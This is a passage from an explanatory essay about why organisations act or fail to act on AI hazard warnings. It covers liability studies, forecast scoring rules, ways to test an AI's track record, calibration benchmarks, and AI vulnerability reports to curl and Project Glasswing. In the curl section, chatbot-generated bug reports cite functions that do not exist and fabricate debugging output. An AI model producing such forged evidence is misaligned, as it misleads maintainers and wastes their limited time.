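Part of the explanation may be that most of the harm from inaction falls on others. A needless referral would have affected OpenAI directly, through an angry user, a complaint about surveillance or a bad headline, while the harm from a missed one fell mainly on a town in another country. An organisation that counts only its own losses will set its threshold for referral too high, even if it calculates perfectly.

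The $4 million redesign is worthwhile if the probability of an accident is above about 5.7%, counting the whole $100 million loss. If insurers, workers and neighbours would bear $80 million of that loss, the company's own threshold rises to about 29%. The director's threshold may be higher still, because the delay will certainly appear in this year's results, while the accident will probably never happen. Telling such a director that the AI is accurate would not help much, because the director does not dispute the probability.

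The person who receives a warning may also lack the authority to act on it. A process engineer who can't stop the pilot run has to pass the warning upwards, and each person who relays it may soften it for fear of looking alarmist. By the time it reaches someone with that authority, "this step could run away" may have become "the team is looking at some thermal questions".

People with authority may also demand near-certainty because they will have to defend the decision. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees, who worked on public health and welfare, said that an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain than a person's, for which there are familiar justifications. A director who halts a project on an engineer's mistaken advice can say that the engineer was well qualified. "The AI told us to" is a worse defence, at least for now, so the director may want more proof from the AI than from the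 engineer even if they are equally reliable. This would look like algorithm aversion to an outside observer, but the director might trust the AI completely and only be worried about defending the decision to the board.

Sometimes nobody has the job of responding. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a separate lawsuit by a woman who had reported a user to OpenAI. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up or restrict the account. The user was later arrested on charges that included communicating bomb threats. If her account is accurate, OpenAI did not act on the warning even though it came from a person and the company had agreed that it was serious.

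These obstacles need different remedies. Money set aside for delays would help a director who believes the warning but can't afford to act on it, but it wouldn't help an engineer who lacks the authority to stop the run. Most research on AI warnings is about helping people judge which ones to believe, which wouldn't help either of them.

### What BlueDot's clients could have done

BlueDot, a Canadian company, uses software to search news reports and official notices in dozens of languages for signs of disease outbreaks, and its epidemiologists check what the software finds. On 31 December 2019 it alerted its clients to a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, later identified as COVID-19. People often cite the alert as a case in which an AI foresaw a pandemic and the world ignored it.

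Wuhan's health authority published a notice about the cluster on the same day as BlueDot's alert, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the cluster that day too. BlueDot's clients received the alert a few days before the WHO's first public outbreak report, on 5 January. Governments that did little in late January and February had plenty of other warnings by then, so a lack of trust in AI can't explain much of the delay.

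The warning also gave clients very little guidance on what to do. Nobody had identified the virus, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January. Most clusters of unexplained pneumonia do not become pandemics. A government that closed its borders on 1 January would have caused enormous disruption to guard against a small probability, and would have had to do the same for many other clusters that never became pandemics.

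Organisations could have taken smaller steps. A hospital could have started asking patients with pneumonia whether they had been to Wuhan, and checked its stock of masks. An airline could have reviewed its plans for sick passengers. A health ministry could have asked a laboratory to be ready to build a test as soon as scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which they did on about 11 January. BlueDot's analysis of airline tickets also ranked Bangkok first among the cities most exposed to travellers from Wuhan, and Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China on 13 January.

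Each of these steps would have been worth taking if the chance of a pandemic had been perhaps 1%, and none would have done much damage if the outbreak had died out. They would not have stopped the pandemic, but they would have given some hospitals and laboratories a few more days or weeks to prepare. A recipient who had to choose between closing the border and doing nothing would reasonably have done nothing, so the alert's usefulness depended on whether somebody had already worked out measures between those two extremes.

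### Liability for ignoring an AI

Ignoring a warning can increase a decision-maker's legal liability. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how jurors might treat a doctor who ignored a warning from an AI. They asked 1,334 US adults to read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the AI's role varied. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

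| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned how often its flags were wrong | 49% | 73% |

Ignoring a correct flag made the radiologist look considerably worse. Agreement from the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Participants decided alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with each other, so the exact percentages would probably differ in a courtroom.

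The last row is the most useful for anyone who has to override warnings. In the brain bleed case, participants became much more forgiving when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. The smaller difference in the cancer case could be due to chance. A director who proceeds despite a flag would therefore benefit from recording the AI's false-alarm rate at the time, along with the result of the test. Having to record the rate also encourages the director to find out what it is.

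Using an AI would make a radiologist lose more lawsuits only if they ignored most of its correct flags, but jurors who punish ignored flags might still make radiologists reluctant to use one. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 50 bleeds, the AI would flag 45 of them, every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, and juries find for the patient as often as participants did. Without the AI, the radiologist would lose 28 lawsuits. If they used the AI and ignored a fifth of its 45 correct flags, they would lose about nine, because they would miss far fewer bleeds. They would have to ignore more than about 78% of the correct flags to lose more lawsuits with the AI than without it.

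Organisations have less incentive to use AI to look for hazards where nobody would otherwise discover who was at fault. A missed bleed shows up on the original scan whether or not the hospital used AI. But if OpenAI had never scanned its users' chats for violence, the families could not accuse it of knowing about the danger and staying silent. The director's company faces a similar temptation not to look, since a written report from an AI is evidence that the company knew. A cautious lawyer might advise it not to ask the AI about hazards.

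Liability may also change behaviour in ways that do not make anyone safer. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, review research on defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra tests or refer patients elsewhere to protect themselves from lawsuits. This raises the cost of care, and it is unclear whether care improves. Doctors also respond to the legal risk they perceive. Their perception is often wrong, and changes in policy may hardly affect it.

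Mansi and Riedl point out that fear of liability could lead doctors to follow an AI against their own judgement, if they expect to be blamed for overriding it, or to ignore it altogether, if they expect to be blamed whatever it recommended. They interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. The physicians worried that they or their colleagues would defer to it in a busy hospital, and they were unsure how to protect themselves legally when using it. So few interviews about an imaginary system can't show which reaction is more common, but they suggest that a rule punishing people who ignore flags might replace some careless overrides with automation bias.

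The law could require organisations to look for certain hazards and specify when they must report them, so that nobody gains by staying ignorant. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold above which AI companies must alert the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that if the decision is left to companies, the only people looking at the safety systems are those who profit from them.

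A common threshold would also take some of the decision away from executives with an interest in the outcome. Its effect would depend heavily on the penalties. A company that faced a large fine for every attack it failed to report, and nothing for needless reports, would send the police all 10,000 accounts. The police would then have to sort out the false alarms, with less information than the company had. To prevent this, a law could protect companies that follow a documented review process in good faith, and require them to publish how many accounts they flag, review and refer.

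### Agreeing on the action in advance

Aid agencies have tried to avoid arguing over each warning by deciding in advance how they will respond. In forecast-triggered action, also called anticipatory action, an agency and its funders choose a forecast, the level that triggers a response, what the response will be, and who will pay for it. When the forecast passes that level, the money goes out without a new appeal or a new debate about whether the danger is real.

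In July 2020 a flood forecast for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh met a trigger of this kind. Under the plan, an early forecast started preparations and a later one, about five days ahead, released the aid. A United Nations emergency fund paid out about $5 million, and the World Food Programme used part of it to send roughly $53 to each of more than 23,000 households.

*Anticipatory cash transfers in climate disaster response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received the money with similar ones that did not. Those that received it were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating somewhat better three months later. This is encouraging, but the programme did not choose the households at random. The comparison households also received no payment from the programme, so the study can't show whether paying people before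 a flood helps them more than paying them the same amount afterwards.

The charity GiveDirectly and the International Rescue Committee have used flood forecasts from Google's AI to trigger similar payments in Nigeria. Evaluators of these programmes need to assess the trigger as well as the payments, because the cash may help a household even if the forecast was wrong.

Cash suits this approach because a false alarm wastes little of it. If the river doesn't flood, a poor family still has $53. If the director's company spent four months on a redesign because of a false alarm, it would gain almost nothing from the delay, so it would need a much more accurate trigger than an aid agency does.

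Floods also have an agreed measure, the height of the river on a gauge. Decades of records show how often a river has passed each level and how well forecasts predicted it, so an agency can estimate how many false alarms a trigger will produce before committing any money. There is no comparable measure of how close a ChatGPT user is to violence, and there are no earlier runs against which to check a warning about a reaction that has never taken place.

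A poorly chosen measure can make an automatic rule slower than human judgement. The World Bank had set up an insurance scheme to pay poor countries during pandemics. Its trigger depended on confirmed deaths and the time since an outbreak began, not on forecasts. Both measures were easy to verify, which investors wanted, but relying on them meant that the scheme did not pay out for COVID-19 until April 2020, almost four months after BlueDot's alert.

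Where the hazard has no agreed measure, an organisation can still make the warning itself the trigger for action. Before the AI reviews the design, the director's company could decide that any flag for a runaway reaction will release $50,000 for a heat-release test, that the pilot run can't begin until a named safety engineer has signed off on the result, and that a bad result will lead to a redesign. The flag is probably false, but nobody would have to persuade the director that it is probably true before the test could go ahead.

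Such a rule works only if the people it binds can't quietly change what counts as a flag. A director who wanted to avoid the test could tell the AI to report only "confirmed" hazards, and the rule would never be triggered. The safety engineer should therefore control the AI's instructions, and anyone who waives the rule should have to give the board a written reason.

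## Establishing credibility through track records and tests

Releasing $50,000 for every flag makes sense only if the AI is roughly as accurate as in the example, where it catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of safe projects. The director has no reason to believe those figures until somebody measures them. A weather service can check its rain forecasts within a season, but a company might wait decades for enough runaway reactions to check an AI's warnings the same way.

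### Scoring forecasts of rare hazards

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If 2% of projects are hazardous, an AI that put the risk of every project at 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which projects to test.

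The Brier score also rewards telling hazardous projects from safe ones. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a hazard as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower scores are better. An AI that gives a probability of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, if the project is hazardous and 0.09 if it is safe. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that a forecaster with a smaller calibration error does not necessarily have a better Brier score.

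*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines the logarithmic score as the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so the score is zero at best and otherwise negative. The table below leaves out the minus sign, so lower numbers are better in both columns. It assumes that 2% of projects are hazardous. The last row shows the AI from the example, giving the correct probability for flagged and unflagged projects.

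| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0200 | Infinite |
| Always 0.01% | 0.0200 | 0.184 |
| Always 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| Always 5% | 0.0205 | 0.110 |
| 27% if flagged, 0.2% if not | 0.0152 | 0.053 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a system that always gives the true average risk from one that never warns. If 2% of projects are hazardous, it would take about 750 projects before the expected gap between the two scores was twice its standard error. At that rate, a system that always says 5% scores worse than one that never warns. If the true rate is b and the forecast is always f, the average score is b(1 − b) + (f − b)², where lower is better, so a forecast of zero scores better whenever f is more than twice b. *The problem with the Brier score* objects to this, arguing that a rough estimate of a small risk is more useful than a denial that the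 risk exists.

The logarithmic score severely penalizes a forecaster for treating a real hazard as nearly impossible. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends it for rare events with serious consequences. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. At a chemical plant, overconfidence about safety is the more dangerous error, so the logarithmic score is the better choice.

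Under the logarithmic score, a single forecast of zero can ruin an otherwise excellent record if the hazard then occurs. Developers sometimes cap the penalty to prevent this. Both scores normally give forecasters the best average result for stating the probabilities they believe, but *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that a logarithmic score capped at a probability of 0.1% does not. An AI that believed a hazard had a one-in-2,000 chance would do slightly better by reporting zero.

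Neither score helps if no hazards occur. In 100 projects with a 2% hazard rate, there is a 13% chance of seeing none, and the system that never warns would then have a perfect record.

### How many hazards a record needs

Suppose an AI misses a share m of all hazards. The chance that it catches n hazards in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, which is close to 3/n. An AI that has caught all of 30 known hazards could therefore be missing up to 10% of hazards overall. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 hazards with no misses, or about 475 with one.

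If one project in 1,000 is hazardous, a company would need about 300,000 projects to encounter 300 hazards, and even at one in 50 it would need 15,000. Safe projects are plentiful, so the company can measure the AI's false-alarm rate long before it knows much about how often the AI misses hazards. A supplier could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate based on thousands of projects while having almost no evidence that its AI catches hazards.

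Exposing a bad detector takes much less evidence than confirming an excellent one. An AI that caught only 30% of hazards, because it missed the same ones in review as it had in design, would have a 2.7% chance of catching three in a row. Even a test with five or ten well-chosen hazards would help the director decide whether to trust the other eleven steps, which the AI did not flag.

The 3/n rule assumes that future hazards will resemble the ones in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a rare kind of failure is absent from a test but appears in use. If one case in 1,000 is of that kind, there is a 74% chance that it will be absent from a test of 300 cases but appear in the next 5,000 cases in use, so an AI could pass the test perfectly and still encounter a kind of case it was never tested on.

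### Past cases, planted hazards and silent trials

The quickest way to collect known hazards is to use past projects. A company could ask the AI to review the design documents of old projects, some of which later proved hazardous, without telling it what happened. The company would need to include safe projects too, because an AI that flagged everything would otherwise look perfect.

Such a test doesn't measure prediction if the AI has already seen the answers, and a language model's training text may include reports on well-known accidents. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tried to separate recall from prediction by grouping 3,000 betting-market questions by when their answers became known. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.216 for always giving the average frequency. The models did no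 better on the earlier questions, which suggests that recall was not a large advantage.

But the separation was imperfect. Li and colleagues counted a question as new if its answer came on or after 30 June 2025. According to their list of training dates, only one of the four Claude models had training data that ended before then. Another model's data ran to January 2026, so it could have included some of the answers. A company's reviewers could easily leave a similar gap, since these researchers did so even though they set out to prevent leaks.

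Unpublished cases are safer for testing an AI's hazard warnings, because the AI may have seen published ones in training. A chemical company's internal records of near misses would work well, provided the AI's developer has never had them. The documents must also date from before anyone found the fault. Someone compiling a file after an accident will emphasize the valve that failed, and the AI could identify the hazard from that emphasis alone.

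Testers can plant hazards in designs instead of finding old ones. Airport security systems insert false images of guns and bombs into X-ray scans of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them. An engineer could take a safe design and reduce the cooling capacity, or alter the figure for the heat a reaction gives off, then see whether the AI warns of the hazard. This can supply 300 hazards in months, in documents much like those the AI will review. Somebody has to keep a list of the altered designs and make sure no one builds them.

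However, engineers can plant only the hazards they think of, which are likely to be the ones they already catch. Suppose the kinds of hazard in the test make up four-fifths of real hazards, and the AI misses 1% of these and half of the rest. Its true miss rate is then about 11%. Planted errors are also a poor test of an AI that reviews its own designs, because they are someone else's errors. The company should instead give the AI designs it made earlier in which another reviewer found a mistake.

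In a silent trial, the AI reviews live projects but nobody who runs them sees its warnings. The AI can't have seen the answers in advance, because they don't exist yet, and the projects are the kind it will face in use. Elangovan and colleagues ran a silent week before their browser extension began to display its flags. A silent trial quickly shows how many flags a team would receive, and checking them shows how many are false.

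A silent trial provides much less evidence about the hazards an AI misses. If one project in 1,000 is hazardous, there is an 82% chance that a trial of 200 projects will include no hazardous ones. The trial also doesn't show how people would respond to warnings, since they receive none. And if the AI flags a reaction that really could run away, it would be wrong for whoever is monitoring the trial to let the pilot run go ahead for the sake of the data. The company should appoint someone beforehand to read the most serious flags and alert the project team, although this removes some of the most informative cases from the trial.

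### When a heeded warning prevents its own confirmation

An AI's track record becomes harder to interpret once people start to act on its warnings. Suppose an AI flags 100 projects, 27 of which would have an accident if nobody intervened. Managers redesign 80 of them, chosen without regard to which warnings are true, and a redesign averts 70% of accidents. About 12 accidents still occur. Anyone who counted accidents would conclude that the AI had exaggerated the risk by more than a factor of two, and the record would look even worse if managers had redesigned all 100.

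The same thing can happen to epidemic forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast 50 simulated epidemics from unlabelled numbers showing the rising phase. A public health measure later cut each epidemic short. The more capable models tended to forecast more growth and so scored worse, though some of their high forecasts might have been reasonable estimates of what would have happened without the measure. A hazard warning should therefore state its condition, such as "if the plant runs as designed", so that a later redesign doesn't count against it.

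Someone still has to find out whether the condition would have led to an accident. In a near-miss review, experts examine the original design after the danger has passed. Even after approving a redesign, the director's company could spend $50,000 to run the heat-release test on the abandoned process, which would show whether the warning was right. Where no such test exists, reviewers have to use judgement, and people who have just paid $4 million for a redesign will want to hear that it was necessary. It would help to choose reviewers from outside the project and not tell them which designs the AI had flagged.

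Randomising who receives warnings measures their benefit more directly. The CONCERN trial, for instance, measured deaths prevented by warnings by comparing two groups of hospital units. This method would be very hard to defend for explosions. If 1.8% of flags are true and a response averts 70% of accidents, researchers would need about 1,140 flagged projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Withholding warnings from one group would allow about 14 accidents that the warnings would have prevented.

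A company can randomise the checks instead of the warnings by delivering every flag, testing every flagged design, and also testing a random sample of unflagged ones. This withholds no warnings and provides at least some evidence about misses, which testing only flagged designs can't provide. The sample can't establish that the miss rate is low when only one unflagged project in 9,500 is hazardous, so most of the evidence for that would still have to come from planted hazards.

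### How well calibrated AI systems are in 2026

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares them with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.102 (lower is better), down from 0.117 for a model released a year earlier, and that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

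Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also suspects some systems of copying the betting-market prices that ForecastBench shows forecasters for some questions. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market price.

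Live tournaments avoid relying on an old human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on the same new questions. A negative score means that the AI team did worse. The AI team improved rapidly, from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a gap far too small to show that either team was better.

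Most of these forecasts concern events that resolve within months and get plenty of news coverage, often with a market price as a guide. There is no market price for the chance that a new reaction will run away. The tests also consist largely of yes-or-no questions, which can hide errors about extreme outcomes. Merrill and colleagues tested models on weekly measles counts from before the vaccine and found that more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse at 20 weeks, because their high-end estimates were too high. A Brier score based on a single threshold did not reveal the decline. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, a model's output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its central estimate still followed the trend and was millions of times too high.

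A model's confidence in its own answers is separate from its forecasts of events. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. The two best models slightly outperformed the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Larger models from the same generation were better calibrated, but newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

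Overconfidence was much greater on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers removed unsuitable ones, leaving 87. The model's stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine of the 87 (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

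How the model chose the problems probably explains part of this. Anyone who picks the most promising items from a long list will pick many whose promise they have overestimated. Similarly, an AI that searches a design for hazards flags the steps it rates most dangerous, so its stated probabilities may be too high for those steps even if they are right on average across all steps.

Overconfident probabilities can still rank cases usefully. ChatGPT solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had assigned a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. In football forecasts, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found that models picked the right result 73.1% of the time when their confidence was relatively high and 49.8% when it was low. A company that can afford ten tests could sensibly test the ten steps that the AI ranks as most dangerous, even if it believes none of the probabilities.

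With enough past cases, the company could also correct the AI's stated confidence levels. Khaitan and colleagues found that ChatGPT solved three of the eight problems for which it had stated 80% to 89% confidence, so a user might read "80%" as about 40%. Eight problems are too few for a reliable correction, and a company with three or four true flags a year would take a very long time to collect enough cases of its own.

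### Whether showing the figures improves decisions

*The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and combinations of the two. Giving participants accuracy figures made them use advice from all three more, and they used the more accurate sources most, whatever the type. A good track record could therefore overcome some of people's resistance to warnings from an AI.

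People can rely more on an AI when it is more accurate and still use its advice poorly. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written statements were lies, with help from an AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but their final judgements correctly ranked a lie as more likely to be false than a truthful statement only 76% of the time. That AI's own judgements did so 90% of the time, so people would have done better to copy them.

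The same people's judgements were further from the AI's when the AI was more confident that someone was lying. This is partly arithmetic, because a person who always answers near the middle of a scale will be further from an extreme judgement than from a mild one. But the gap did not grow with confidence when the AI judged a statement truthful, so arithmetic can't explain all of it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to accuse someone of lying. A reviewer might be similarly reluctant to report a ChatGPT user to the police, but less reluctant to test a reactor.

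In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%, and explanations did not raise it further. The more confident people were before they saw the AI's answer, the less likely they were to adopt it. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

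Showing a confidence figure with each answer has worked less well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which these figures did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. It cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the confidence the AI stated. This is consistent with people losing trust in an AI after seeing it make errors. Hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not improve accuracy.

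Unlike these participants, the director can buy a heat-release test when the AI is unsure. People who have only their own judgement to fall back on may do no better for knowing that the AI is unsure. A confidence figure is more likely to improve a decision if people can use it to decide when to seek other evidence.

Decision-makers also need to know how high a probability justifies action. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) simulated security analysts handling alerts about network attacks. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm, analysts should investigate any alert with a probability above about 9%. Simulated analysts who saw raw confidence scores and waited for 70% missed many more attacks. The researchers programmed them to wait, so the result shows how much harm this mistake would do, not how often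 real analysts make it.

The AI's report could show its estimate beside the thresholds above which a test or a redesign is worthwhile. In the earlier example, the flagged reaction has an estimated 1.8% chance of being hazardous, and the assumed costs put the thresholds at about 0.4% for a test and 5.7% for a redesign. A director who saw only the 1.8% might take it as permission to proceed. None of these experiments tried such a display on people who would have to pay for the response. The safety engineer should set the thresholds, since an AI that chose them itself could make almost any flag look urgent.

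## Establishing credibility through evidence others can check

The easier and more conclusive the test of a warning, the less the recipient has to trust its source. A company needs hundreds of known hazards to measure how often an AI misses one, and it can't collect that many before the pilot run. But the director can act on the flag without knowing much about the AI, because a heat-release test gives the same result whoever suggested it. Doctors who received a TREWS alert were in a similar position, since they could examine the patient.

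With the costs assumed earlier, the $50,000 test is worthwhile if the chance of a hazard is above about 0.4%. The risk of a false alarm, which would lead to a $4 million redesign of a safe reaction, raises that threshold more than the test's price does. A $500 test that never erred would be worth running at any probability above about one in 130,000, so even an anonymous letter could be enough reason to run it.

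Someone who reports a software flaw can often let readers check the report by attaching a reproducer, a short program or set of steps that triggers the flaw on their own computers.

### AI reports at the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. For years the project paid a bounty to people who reported security flaws. During 2025, chatbots flooded it with invalid reports, which many developers call "slop". Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, dissects one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function it blamed did not exist, the crash never happened, and the output from a debugging tool was made up. The report thus included a forgery of the very evidence that would have proved it, so a reader had to run the test to learn anything.

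Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) explains that checking a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several members of a seven-person team. The effort of writing a report had previously screened out weak ones, but with chatbots, writing one took almost no effort. If a bounty pays $1,000 and a report has a 1% chance of winning it, few people would spend a day writing the report for an expected $10, but many would spend a minute prompting a chatbot.

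The project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. It ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

The curl team would have been wrong to reject every AI report. In one week of December 2025, two of the six reports it received were clearly slop, but all three confirmed flaws then awaiting publication had come from AI tools, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* reports that by May 2026, scans with several AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year. The worst reports and many of the best findings came from AI, so the team could tell little about a report's value from knowing that an AI had written it.

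Reports then improved quickly. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the slop began, although reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. Better AI models and tools probably explain much of the change, since developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Ending curl's bounty may also have helped curl, but it could not have affected those projects. By October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg described slop as practically gone and noted that AI reports often came with good reproducers.

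### What a reproducer can prove

Two scans with Anthropic's models show how much judgement is still needed even when most findings are real. The first used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had initially withheld from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. The second, described in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), came from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that checks important open-source software (whose code anyone may read and reuse).

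| Scan of curl | Reported as vulnerabilities | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs, or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The OSS Scanner reports came with reproducers, and 41 of the 45 (91%) identified real problems, but only five (11%) identified vulnerabilities, all of low severity. A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves under certain conditions, but someone still has to judge whether those conditions would ever arise and whether an attacker could exploit the fault. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains about AI reports that combine options in ways no real application is likely to. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for calling a minor fault a vulnerability, which lowered the number of vulnerabilities.

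In one of the 45 findings, the suggested fix would have replaced curl's correct method with one that introduced the vulnerability the finding described. A developer who applied every suggested fix because the source was usually right would have made curl less safe.

Similarly, the heat-release test can show that the reaction runs away above a certain temperature, but an engineer still has to work out whether the plant could reach that temperature.

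Reproducers also let developers make the AI do the first round of checking. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had tried AI scans before but found too many false positives to use them widely. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a newer system in which the AI writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, and drops the suspicion if the test doesn't trigger the flaw. Willison (2026) quotes the Mozilla engineers' description of the earlier imbalance, in which asking a model for a "problem" took little effort but responding to it took a lot of time and work. Having the AI run the test before anyone reads the warning shifts much of that work back to the sender.

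### When repair becomes the limit

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find flaws in important software. The table shows the totals that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November for open-source software.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
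| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Not every finding went through the stages in order, because Anthropic reported 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review. Still, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws.

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, compared with the 11% that curl accepted as vulnerabilities. Much of this gap may come from definitions, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers will not fix among valid findings. If curl had counted every real problem, its figure would have been 91%. The firms had also reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes serious ones, so the rate might be lower for the rest.

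VulnCheck, a security vendor, is much less impressed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is weak evidence that the others were harmless, because the purpose of a private warning is to let developers fix a flaw before attackers use it. But it isn't evidence that attackers would have used them either. VulnCheck's stronger criticism concerns repair. Between September and November, Anthropic's public ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. (The ledger showed 217 fixes in all, fewer than the 629 on the dashboard, so the 15 is probably an undercount.)

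How quickly flaws get patched seems to depend heavily on who does the repairs. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of its own browser while testing the same model. Firms that used another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic suggests that these firms were faster because they could change their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with whoever found the flaw.

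Curl received about ten new reports a day during one stretch of October, as Stenberg recounts in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took four hours to assess, a day's reports would require 40 hours of work. The project responded by moving reports of low and medium severity to a public page, where outsiders can help assess them and fix the flaws. This lets attackers see the flaws earlier, a drawback that Stenberg acknowledges and considers unavoidable.

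Waiting is becoming riskier too, because other people's models increasingly find the same flaws. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic gives this as its reason for shortening the time before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies to flaws reported from January 2027. A shorter deadline may make maintainers prioritize these fixes, but it doesn't give them more time to do the work.

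If tests confirmed hazards in five of a chemical company's projects and the company had engineers to redesign only one, better evidence would help it choose which to fix first, but the other four projects would have to wait or stop.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

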